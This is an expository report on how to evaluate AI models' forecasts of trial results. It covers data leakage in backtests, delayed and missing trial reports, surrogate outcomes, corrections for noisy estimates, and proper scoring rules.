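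Sometimes a forecaster can infer the answer to a question from the fact that the question was included. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster that knows it will be graded in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if a survival trial due to finish in 2029 appears in a 2026 backtest, its researchers probably stopped it early because the drug was clearly working, clearly failing or causing harm. In two existing forecasting datasets, they found that at least 3.8% and 10% of the questions had answers that could be deduced in this way. The remedy is to include only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the grading date, which excludes trials whose planned completion date has not passed.

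Questions written from published articles can also give away the answer, because articles tend to cover what happened rather than what did not. On one set of questions generated from news reports, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. A question about liver damage at week 6 of a trial may exist only because a paper reported some. Writing questions from the trial's registered plan avoids this problem.

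Two other problems can distort a backtest even when no result has leaked. The model may have read human forecasts of the same outcome, such as analysts' predictions for a company's drug, which makes comparing the model with human experts partly circular. Outcomes can also be correlated. If a third of the trials test drugs that work in the same way, a model that confidently predicts the same result for all of them could rank first through one lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods.

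### Searching the web as of a past date

Many forecasting systems search the web before answering. In a backtest, limiting the search to pages published before the forecast date does not reliably keep out later information. Websites update pages without changing the date, and an old article may have a new headline in its sidebar. The order of the results can also reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 and found the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominent in the results, although it became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for the knee tablet might similarly rank an obscure laboratory study highly because the trial later succeeded.

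In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much information about outcomes gets past date filters. Starting on 14 September 2026, they ran searches on 150 open prediction-market questions through four commercial services, repeating them every two days and saving the results. After the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions, with and without a date filter. A language model that knew the outcomes judged whether the new results all but stated the answer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the filtered results. The last column gives its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

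| Search results | Outcome revealed, no filter | Outcome revealed, date filter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, repeated later | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated later | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated later | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, saved at the time | 10% | not needed | 0.224 |

The 10% in the last row consists mostly of false alarms and outcomes that were already public. Exa's filter removed pages with late dates but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. An evaluator who relied on the filter would have reported an excellent Brier score of 0.080, but the same model scored 0.224 on evidence available at the time.

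Tao and colleagues keep the result from later forecasters by letting them read only saved search results. Nothing in those files can postdate the forecast, whatever dates the pages show, and every model gets the same evidence. But someone has to start saving search results before the outcome is known, and each model can search only what the original queries found.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) take a different approach in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. Their benchmark, FABench, can recreate past dates without advance planning. Its first release has 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Half the slots in each list of search results go to an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date, plus 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood then. The ranking uses only documents in the archive, so later events cannot affect it. The other half go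 to live web pages, which a second language model screens first without seeing the question or the answer. If it knew the answer, it might remove a genuine early forecast because the forecast turned out to be right.

The reviewer model withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. When it examined 3,087 pages at two levels of effort, its decisions agreed on 95.7%, though it could miss the same leaks at both levels. Forecasting scores are better evidence that the screening worked. On a 100-point scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, forecasters scored at most 1.5 points higher with access to screened web pages than with the archive alone, so little can have leaked through. The first release was less strict about its questions, some of which were written with the outcomes visible.

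Neither system was built for trials, and a news archive will lack many registry entries and conference abstracts, so an evaluator would have to save those separately. An archive also can't remove what a model learned in training, so the forecast date must still fall after the training cutoff.

These findings cast doubt on one result from CT Open. When o3-mini could search the web, its accuracy on the Summer comparative effect questions rose from 59.8% to 92.8%. The searches were done after the fact, with pages filtered by publication date. Wang and colleagues checked those dates with some care, but updated pages could still have revealed trial results. With about 50 questions, the gain may also be partly due to chance.

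### Testing for leakage that got through

Precautions may not prevent all leakage, so evaluators also look for signs of it in the forecasts. The simplest test is to ask the model to flag any result it recalls. The models in Vivalt's study flagged nothing in the 39 candidate papers, but they flagged some results in papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures. The test can therefore detect leakage, though nobody knows how often it fails to.

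That uncertainty affects how many papers the test needs. If the results of a share c of papers have leaked and the model flags a share q of those, the chance of seeing no flags in n papers is (1 − cq)ⁿ. If a model flags half of the leaked results and 15% of papers have leaked, a test with 39 papers still has a 5% chance of producing no flags. Ruling out leakage in more than 5% of papers with the same confidence would take about 120 papers. Using several models from different developers, as Vivalt did, improves the odds of detecting leakage.

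A model can also benefit from a result without being able to report it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × actual result

Let w be the fraction of the distance to the trial result that leakage moves a forecast, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for perfect recall. Leakage multiplies the error by 1 − w, and so multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². Moving a forecast halfway to the result removes 75% of its squared error, and moving it 30% of the way removes 51%.

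This is a problem for a second test, which drops the best-predicted studies because the model may have remembered their results. Vivalt removed up to half of the papers in each sample (18 of 36, 16 of 32 and 10 of 21). Every model still beat a benchmark that predicted each paper's effect from the average of the other remaining papers. This is good evidence that a few perfectly remembered papers don't explain the whole result, although the smallest sample shrank to 11 papers and a few outliers strongly affect the average error.

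The test is much weaker against partial memories of surprising results. Suppose a model would miss a trial's result by 0.4 SD without leakage and by 0.2 SD with it. Leakage then cuts the squared error from 0.16 to 0.04. But 0.2 SD is still a big miss compared with the median of 0.053 SD for GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in Vivalt's study. The evaluator would probably keep the trial and drop others in which leakage mattered far less.

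A third test compares accuracy before and after the knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that the simple version does not work. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers should not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the questions that resolved earlier. A model has fresher background knowledge about events close to its cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

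They propose two fixes. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since background knowledge should go stale gradually while memorized answers stop abruptly. The second is to compare the model with another that cannot have seen any of the answers but whose accuracy fades with time in a similar way. Any extra drop in the first model's accuracy across the cutoff is the estimate of leakage. The comparison of Opus 4.5 with GPT-5 on the CT Open sets is a rough version of the second method.

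To check the method, Zhang and Stadie deliberately introduced leakage. They gave two copies of an open-weight model extra training on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. Training on one document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score on a question by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063. At the artificial cutoff, error jumped by 0.052 in the contaminated copy and 0.012 in the clean one.

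They then tested commercial models and found one clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, based on 60 questions before that date and 339 after it. They found no significant leakage for the other models, but even with 1,646 questions in the full set, the tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more.

The number of trials needed follows from the standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting leakage at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. If leakage lowers the average squared error by Δ, and squared errors vary between trials with a standard deviation of σ, the number of trials needed on each side of the cutoff is

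n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

With σ = 0.04 and Δ = 0.01, about 250 trials are needed on each side. Comparing two models on the same trials can reduce that number, because a trial that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.02, about 63 trials on each side are enough.

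## Waiting for results, and allowing for results that never appear

An evaluator who records forecasts in advance often has to wait years for the results, and some never appear. The wait limits which models anyone can grade, and the missing results can make a poor forecaster look good.

### From registration to a public result

As *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains, US law requires researchers to register many trials of drugs and medical devices within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must report summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, the day they collect the last measurement of the main outcome. If the knee-tablet trial took 18 months to enrol its patients, its timeline might look like this:

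| Month | Stage |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researchers register the trial and enrol the first patient |
| 18 | The last patient enrols |
| 21 | The last patient rates their pain at week 12 (primary completion) |
| 33 | The legal deadline for reporting results passes |
| 35 | The researchers submit results, after a typical delay |

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Researchers had met the deadline for 40.9% of them and had submitted results, on time or late, for 63.8%. The median delay after primary completion was 424 days, 59 days over the one-year limit.

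In April 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of studies past their reporting deadline and very likely to fall under the rules had no results on the registry. That is lower than the 36% missing in 2019, but the samples may differ. The law firm King & Spalding notes in its briefing, *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, that the agency did not disclose the period it examined.

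Enforcement has been light. The FDA can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, but by 2021 it had issued only four notices of noncompliance and collected no money (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*). It still sends these notices, most recently to two biotech companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

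Some trials take much longer than the knee example. Narayan and colleagues found that randomized trials of newly approved drugs averaged 841 days from primary completion to posting results in 2016 and 1,226 days in 2020. Those averages leave out trials that never posted results. In CT Open's Winter 2025 set, 11% of the trials had started before 2020, so at least five years passed before anyone published their results. The reporting rules exempt phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people. *Seamless trials in oncology* reports that only 24% of a sample of 1,051 early-phase cancer trials had results on the registry within 24 months.

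Economics trials face no comparable legal deadline. In *Pathways from Registration to Publication*, Leight, Asri and Imai (2024) followed 898 field trials registered with the American Economic Association between 2013 and 2016. They found journal articles for 60%, working papers for 18%, other output for 9% and nothing for 14%. About 22% of the published trials were registered only after the article came out, so they are useless for forecasting. Among trials published in a later year than they were registered, the median gap was four years, and nearly half took five or more. Evaluators who accept working papers will usually wait less.

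Even a published trial may not report results for many of its registered hypotheses. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) listed over 5,000 hypotheses from 318 studies on the same registry and found results for 42% of them eight to nine years after registration. Unfinished studies do not account for most of this gap. In an earlier analysis of the registry, Hoces de la Guardia (2024) found that even among studies that had produced a paper, 49% of hypotheses had no result.

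### The newest models have the fewest gradable trials

If a model forecasts the knee trial's result at registration, its grade arrives 35 months later. The cutoffs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were only about four months apart. At that pace, about eight newer models would appear before the results came out, and the grade would apply to a model that few people still used.

The evaluator can shorten the wait by asking about trials already under way, since an unpublished result is as unavailable to the model in month 34 of a trial as in month 0. The limit is then the number of trials that first report after the model's cutoff. If 30 suitable trials report each month, a model two months past its cutoff has 60 gradable trials and a model one year past has 360. The standard error of an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the newer model's is about 2.4 times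 as large. This problem arose in Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, where the sample shrank from 36 papers to 21 for the newest model.

A stricter rule, which requires the trial itself to have finished after the cutoff, excludes more comparisons. In September 2026, Koyun had 878 comparisons between trial arms on yes-or-no outcomes for testing. Only 217 came from trials completed after December 2023, the cutoff of the open-weight model Llama 3.1, even though that cutoff was almost three years old.

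Delay is an even bigger obstacle to training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A computer can check a sum or a piece of code within seconds, so a model can train on millions of them. The knee trial would produce one score after 35 months, long after the training run had ended.

Trial results are also scarce. Koyun found 30,119 completed phase 2 and phase 3 studies with results on ClinicalTrials.gov, which began accepting results in 2008. That averages about 1,700 a year across all of medicine. People ask AI systems far more causal questions than that, and most concern choices that no trial has tested.

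Developers could train on old results instead. CT Open's training set has more than 15,000 questions about 7,292 trials, but 91% of those trials started before 2020, and their results may well be in a current model's training data. Rewarding the model for correct forecasts could then train it to recall results rather than predict them. The model would also learn from reported trials, which may differ from unreported ones.

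### Which results are late or missing

Large companies report faster than other sponsors. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that the odds of meeting the reporting deadline were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for sponsors outside industry and the US government, and about 12 times as high for sponsors running many trials as for those running few. Trials with quick outcomes, such as pain at week 12, finish before trials that count deaths over five years. A sample of early results will therefore contain too many company trials and too many short-term outcomes.

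The number of slow trials an evaluation misses depends on how the evaluator picks trials. An evaluator who follows every trial that started in the same month and stops after three years will miss those that take longer to report. CT Open uses trials that first report results during a three-month window, whenever they began. Slow trials from earlier years then make up for recent ones that are still pending, and if the number of new trials is fairly steady, the mix resembles all trials that eventually report. Both approaches miss trials that never report.

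The greatest danger to the grade is that whether a trial is reported may depend on its result. The FDA says that companies often fail to disclose negative results, so the public record contains too many successes. It gives no figures for how the missing trials turned out, which would be hard to know.

In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) analysed about 100,000 political science articles. Of those that used statistical methods, fewer than 2% reported only null (not statistically significant) findings in their abstracts. Yet Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that 64% of the available results in their economics sample were null. Both figures can be true, because a paper may test a dozen hypotheses and mention only the significant ones in its abstract. An evaluator who takes results from abstracts will therefore find a much larger share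 of significant results than one who takes them from the tables.

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues also ran an experiment on the researchers whose results were missing. They sent some of them a report with the known results filled in and asked them to complete it, in some cases offering paid help. This raised the share of hypotheses with available results by about 6 percentage points. The new results were null about as often as the existing ones, which suggests that the researchers who supplied them had not been holding back null results in particular, though those who never replied may have been.

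The researchers explained why 653 hypotheses had no results. Of these, 18% belonged to interventions that had failed or never taken place, and 31% to interventions that went ahead but produced no data. For another 20%, the researchers had the data but had not finished the analysis. Because failed programmes leave no results to grade against, a forecaster who is too optimistic about whether schools or clinics can deliver a programme will never be marked down for it.

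### How missing failures flatter an optimist

Suppose 100 drug trials finish in the same month. In 40 of them, the drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, and in the other 60 it makes no difference, so the average effect is 4 points. For simplicity, assume that the trials measure these effects without error.

Suppose that successful trials report sooner and more often than failed ones, and that an evaluator grades two forecasters by their average squared error. The optimistic forecaster predicts 7 points for every drug, and the cautious one predicts 4. Neither can tell the drugs apart, but the cautious forecaster has the right average.

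| Time of grading | Successes reported | Failures reported | Average reported effect | Squared error, optimist | Squared error, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 28 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 7 | 21 | 30 |
| After 3 years | 35 of 40 | 35 of 60 | 5 | 29 | 26 |
| If every trial reported | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 4 | 33 | 24 |

On the results reported after one year, the optimist's average forecast is exactly right, and its squared error is 30% lower than the cautious forecaster's. If all the results were reported, its error would be 38% higher. The overall reporting rates, 40% after one year and 70% after three, are close to the published figures for US trials. The difference in reporting rates between successful and failed trials is invented, and the real difference may be smaller.

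More trials would not help, since 10,000 trials with the same reporting rates would give the same averages. But the evaluator can calculate how much the missing trials could change the average. After three years, the 70 reported effects add up to 350 points. If each of the other 30 effects lies between 0 and 10 points, the average over all 100 trials lies between 3.5 and 6.5, so the optimist's 7 is too high. After one year, with 60 trials missing, the range is 2.8 to 8.8, which is too wide to show which forecaster has the better average.

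This calculation requires a complete list of the trials, so the evaluator should fix the list when collecting the forecasts and publish the number of trials still pending with every score. The model has already made a forecast for each missing trial, and if those forecasts are much lower than the ones for trials that reported, the missing trials probably went worse. Similar forecasts are weaker evidence that the missing trials went equally well, because a model that cannot tell good drugs from bad ones would also produce them. The evaluator may be able to recover some of the missing results by writing to the researchers.

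### Getting an answer sooner

The quickest option is to run a new experiment. An evaluator can record a model's forecast of how a message will change opinions, show the message to a random half of an online panel, and measure the effect within days. The evaluator can also make sure the results are published. But this works only for treatments that can be shown on a screen, and the outcome is usually what people say a few minutes later. A message that makes people say they are more willing to exercise may not lead them to exercise more.

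Technology companies run fast experiments on behaviour. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines a short-run effect as the effect after seven days or after the length of a typical experiment. Companies often want to know the effect at a much later date, so some estimate it by multiplying the short-run effect by a conversion factor. Medical researchers likewise use surrogate outcomes, early measurements that stand in for later ones, such as tumour size for survival.

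Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome. The method needs two sets of data. One is the experiment, where researchers know who received the treatment and how they were doing early on. The other is a set of historical records that contain both early and late outcomes. The calculation has three steps:

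1. In the historical records, estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of early outcomes and background characteristics. This estimate is the surrogate index.
2. Use the early outcomes and characteristics of each person in the experiment to calculate their index.
3. Subtract the comparison group's average index from the treatment group's.

Suppose past records show that each extra quarter of work in the first year and a half goes with a 6-percentage-point higher chance of having a job nine years later. If a training programme adds half a quarter of work, its estimated long-term effect is 0.5 × 6 = 3 percentage points. Athey and colleagues applied this method to a job-training experiment in California. Employment rates from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller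 than if they had waited for the full nine years of data. The standard error is smaller because the predictions from early employment leave out later ups and downs unrelated to it.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes another successful check, against revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from the effects on actual revenue.

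*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method, which early data cannot fully test. First, treatment in the experiment must be as good as random after accounting for recorded characteristics. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the early outcomes and characteristics must capture the treatment's entire effect on the late outcome, a condition called surrogacy. Third, the link between early and late outcomes must be the same in the historical records as in the experiment.

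Surrogacy would fail if the training programme also gave people a certificate that helped them only years later, and the index would miss that part of the benefit. The index can also overstate an effect. Healthy people tend to work more both early and late, so half of the 6-point link might reflect health rather than early work. The programme's true effect would then be 1.5 points instead of 3. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden causes inflate estimates. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early outcome but worsens the late one.

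That happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are at greater risk of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The trial tested whether suppressing them would save lives, and it randomized only patients in whom a drug had already been shown to work on the heartbeats. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, a difference of 4.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2. The researchers stopped giving the drugs early. (Doctors have since applied the finding to heart conditions that CAST did not study, which *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes as going beyond the evidence.)

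The drugs reduced extra heartbeats but not deaths, so an evaluator who graded forecasts on heartbeats alone would have given full marks to an AI system that recommended them. A surrogate index built from earlier patients' records could have made matters worse by predicting fewer deaths from the drop in extra beats. A language model may have learned the same link from medical writing, so its forecast could agree with the index and also be wrong. It is safer to ask for separate forecasts of heartbeats and deaths at the start, grade the heartbeat forecast when the early data arrive, and grade the death forecast only after the deaths have been counted.

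## Scoring a forecast against a noisy estimate

Evaluators compare a forecast with a trial's estimate of the average effect, which includes chance error. Even a forecaster who knew the true average effect would therefore rarely match the estimate exactly. A score that ignores this error makes every forecaster look worse than they are, especially on small trials.

### Separating the forecaster's error from the trial's

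Let f be the forecast, τ the true average effect and e the trial's chance error, so that the reported effect is τ + e. The squared error against the reported effect is

(f − τ − e)² = (f − τ)² − 2(f − τ)e + e²

The evaluator wants the first term on the right. Random assignment makes e average zero, so the middle term also averages zero as long as the forecast is independent of e. The last term averages to the squared standard error. Therefore

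expected squared error against the reported effect = squared error against the true effect + (standard error)²

To correct for the noise, the evaluator subtracts the trial's squared standard error from the forecast's raw squared error. Suppose the forecast is 0.10 SD and the trial's estimate is 0.04 SD, with a standard error of 0.05 SD. The raw squared error is 0.06² = 0.0036, and the corrected squared error is 0.0036 − 0.0025 = 0.0011.

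That figure means little for a single trial and can be negative, which is impossible for a true squared error. Suppose the true effect is 0.07, so the forecast is off by 0.03 and the true squared error is 0.0009. For simplicity, let the chance error be either −0.05 or +0.05, with equal probability.

| Reported effect | Raw squared error | Corrected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0064 | 0.0039 |
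| 0.12 | 0.0004 | −0.0021 |
| Average | 0.0034 | 0.0009 |

Neither corrected value is close to 0.0009, but their average is exactly 0.0009. The evaluator should keep the negative values when averaging over trials, because replacing them with zero would give an average of about 0.002 here, more than double the true error. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt makes this correction for every question that has a standard error.

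Leakage breaks the independence that the correction relies on. If a model has seen the result and repeats it, its raw error is zero and its corrected error is −0.0025. A clearly negative average over many trials therefore suggests that results have leaked or that the standard errors are too large, since the usual cautious formula can overestimate them. The correction also doesn't remove bias in the trial estimates, so optimistic forecasts still have an advantage when failed trials go unreported.

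When two forecasters are scored on the same trials, the correction never changes which one ranks higher, because the evaluator subtracts the same amount from both errors. It does change the ratio of their errors. If their average raw errors are 0.0050 and 0.0040 and the average squared standard error is 0.0030, the first forecaster's error is 25% larger before the correction and twice as large after it. When forecasters are scored on different trials, raw scores can also get the order wrong. For example, a model tested on small trials could rank below an equally good one tested on large trials. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) warns generally that ordinary scores may misrank forecasts checked against data with different amounts of noise.

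### The noise ceiling

Evaluators often express accuracy as skill, the share of a reference forecast's squared error that a better forecast removes:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean squared error / reference's mean squared error)

A perfect forecaster would still have a mean squared error equal to the average squared standard error, so its skill would be below 1. The noise ceiling is the most skill any forecaster could show without luck.

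Suppose the reported effects in a set of trials have a variance of 0.0100, and the average squared standard error is 0.0025. A reference that predicts the average effect for every trial has a mean squared error of 0.0100. A perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.0025, so the maximum skill is 1 − 0.0025/0.0100 = 0.75. A forecaster with a mean squared error of 0.0055 has a skill of 0.45, which is 60% of the maximum. Subtracting the noise of 0.0025 from both the forecaster's error and the reference's error also gives 60%, since 1 − 0.0030/0.0075 = 0.60.

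The ceiling is higher when the trials are larger or the true effects vary more. Koyun estimates it at about 0.9 for yes-or-no outcomes in registered drug trials. The ceiling also depends on the reference. If the average effect in the example is 0.10, a reference that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.0100 + 0.10² = 0.0200, and the ceiling rises to 0.875.

The term "noise ceiling" is common in neuroscience, where researchers test how well computer models predict recordings of brain activity. They can estimate the noise by presenting the same picture or sound several times. Evaluators of trial forecasts can rarely repeat a trial, but they can use each trial's standard error. For correlations, the ceiling is the square root of the figure above, √0.75 ≈ 0.87. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that neuroscientists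 often confuse the two ceilings. In the example, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.70 has reached 81% of the 0.87 ceiling, but an evaluator who divides by 0.75 would get 93%. Maier and colleagues also found that the standard ways of estimating the ceiling put it too low in some settings, which makes models look closer to perfect than they are. Overstated standard errors would do the same for trial forecasts.

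### Correlation, direction and size

The same forecasts can look very different under different scores. In the table below, one forecaster ranks four trials perfectly but predicts twice the actual effect for each. The other makes small errors in both directions. The table ignores chance error to keep the comparison simple.

| | Reported effect (SD) | Doubled forecast | Rough forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
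| Trial 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Trial 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Trial 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Trial 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with results | | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Correct signs | | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.0188 | 0.0011 |

A forecast that doubles an effect is off by the size of the effect, and so is a forecast of zero. The doubled forecasts therefore have no skill relative to a forecast of no effect, even though they correlate perfectly with the effects. Predicting the average effect of 0.125 for every trial would cut their squared error by five sixths.

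This happens with real forecasts too. The GPT-4 simulations that Shao and colleagues reanalysed had a correlation of 0.81 with the human results, but barely beat a forecast of zero until they were rescaled. Ashokkumar and colleagues, who ran the simulations, reported that the simulations systematically overestimated the effects. A high correlation may be enough for a charity choosing the best of four programmes to fund, but not for one that needs to know whether a programme's benefit exceeds its cost.

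Correlation also depends on how the evaluator codes the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster predicts 0.10 and 0.12 for two outcomes, and the results are 0.12 and 0.10. The correlation is −1. If the evaluator reverses the direction of the second outcome, by counting days well instead of days ill, its forecast becomes −0.12 and its result −0.10. The correlation is now +1, although each forecast is still off by 0.02.

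Sign accuracy has a different weakness because the trial's estimate can have the wrong sign. If the true effect is 0.05 SD and the standard error is also 0.05 SD, the estimate will be negative about 16% of the time, and a forecaster who correctly predicted a positive effect will be marked wrong.

Some evaluators count a forecast as correct if it falls within a chosen margin of the result. Shao and colleagues examine a stricter version, an equivalence test, which a simulation passes only if the 90% confidence interval for its error lies entirely inside the margin. Because the trial's estimate is itself imprecise, confirming a match to within 0.10 SD requires more than about 540 participants in each of the trial's two groups, however many simulated people the evaluator adds. A margin of 0.20 SD requires about 136 per group. A pass may still be weak evidence that the simulation is accurate,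 because a forecast of zero also passes whenever the measured effect is small and precise. At a margin of 0.20 SD, GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 comparisons, and a forecast of zero would have passed on 42 of those 58.

Absolute error is easier to interpret than squared error, since an average of 0.03 SD means that forecasts typically miss by about that much. It is also less sensitive to a few large misses, whereas in squared error a miss of 0.50 counts as much as 100 misses of 0.05. But *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) proves that noise in the trial estimate can change which forecaster has the lower absolute error. Noise that averages zero does not change the expected difference in squared error between two forecasters.

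For example, suppose one forecaster misses every true effect by 0.04 SD, while another is exactly right on half the trials and misses by 0.07 SD on the rest. The second has the lower average absolute error, 0.035 against 0.040. If both are instead scored against reported effects with normally distributed chance errors and a standard error of 0.05, the second forecaster's expected absolute error rises to about 0.057 and the first's to about 0.052, so the second now looks worse. Expected squared error favours the first forecaster by 0.00085 with or without the noise. Evaluators can report absolute error to describe the typical miss, but squared error is the safer basis for ranking.

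### Scores that reward honest uncertainty

A forecaster can also state how likely each result is. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reported effect will exceed 0.05 SD, the usual measure is again the Brier score. The question has to be about the reported effect because the true effect is never observed.

Because the Brier score squares the gap between probability and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 70%. Stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30, which is worse. If the evaluator used the absolute difference instead, stating 70% would give 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

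A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with first trying, in 1950, to devise a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. Developers who reward an AI model with an improper score during training likewise teach it to misstate its uncertainty.

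Two strictly proper rules are common for a forecast that covers the whole range of possible effects. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the actual result. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, and a reported effect y, it is

log score = log s + (y − m)²/(2s²) + a constant

The other is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

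CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average over those draws. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the result, and the second subtracts an amount that grows with the forecast's spread. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. Lower scores are better under both rules.

The choice between the log score and the CRPS can decide which forecaster wins. Suppose two forecasters both centre their forecasts on 0.10 SD, one with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the other with 0.05. The narrow forecast scores better when the result is exactly 0.10 and worse when it is 0.20. To make up for one result of 0.20, the narrow forecaster needs 11 results of 0.10 under the log score but only three under the CRPS. After five results of 0.10 and one of 0.20, the narrow forecaster is ahead under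 the CRPS and behind under the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the evaluator should choose the rule before seeing any scores. The log score suits decisions in which false confidence could do serious harm, such as whether to give a drug with a possible fatal side effect.

### Forecasting the reported effect and checking the intervals

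A trial's chance error widens a forecast of the reported effect by a definite amount, because the variances add:

(spread for the reported effect)² = (spread for the true effect)² + (standard error)²

Suppose a model's forecast of the true effect has a mean of 0.10 SD and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the trial will have a standard error of 0.04. The forecast of the reported effect then has a standard deviation of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. An 80% interval runs from 0.062 to 0.138 for the true effect and from 0.036 to 0.164 for the reported one. If the evaluator checks the true-effect interval against reported effects, the interval will contain only about 56% of them, so a perfectly calibrated model will look badly overconfident.

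The evaluator can avoid this by asking for a forecast of the reported effect, though the model then has to guess the standard error from the planned number of participants. The evaluator can also ask for a forecast of the true effect, then widen it using the published standard error. *Properization* (2018) derives this method for the CRPS, assuming the noise is additive and independent of the true value. The forecast should be widened only once, whether by the model or by the evaluator.

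The evaluator can instead leave the forecast alone and correct the score. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, describe a corrected log score that replaces (y − m)² with (y − m)² − (standard error)². This is the same subtraction as before, and it gives the right score on average. They also propose a less erratic version that uses what the evaluator already knows about the spread of true effects. If true effects average 0.10 with a variance of 0.0075, and the squared standard error is 0.0025, a reported effect of 0.20 suggests a true effect of about 0.175. The evaluator then scores the forecast against the likely range around 0.175. This version requires an extra assumption about how true effects vary.

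To check coverage, the evaluator counts how many reported effects fall inside the stated intervals. About 80% should fall inside 80% intervals, but chance makes the count vary. With 40 independent trials, the standard error of the coverage is √(0.8 × 0.2/40) ≈ 0.063, so anything from about 68% to 92% is consistent with good calibration. With 400 trials, the range narrows to between 76% and 84%. The evaluator should also count the misses on each side, because the forecasts are too low if 20% of results lie above the intervals and none below, even though coverage is exactly 80%.

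A forecaster can reach 80% coverage without knowing anything, by giving enormous intervals for four trials in five and tiny ones for the rest. Koyun therefore recommends reporting the width of the intervals alongside their coverage. The interval score combines the two and is proper. For an 80% interval, it equals the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside the interval.

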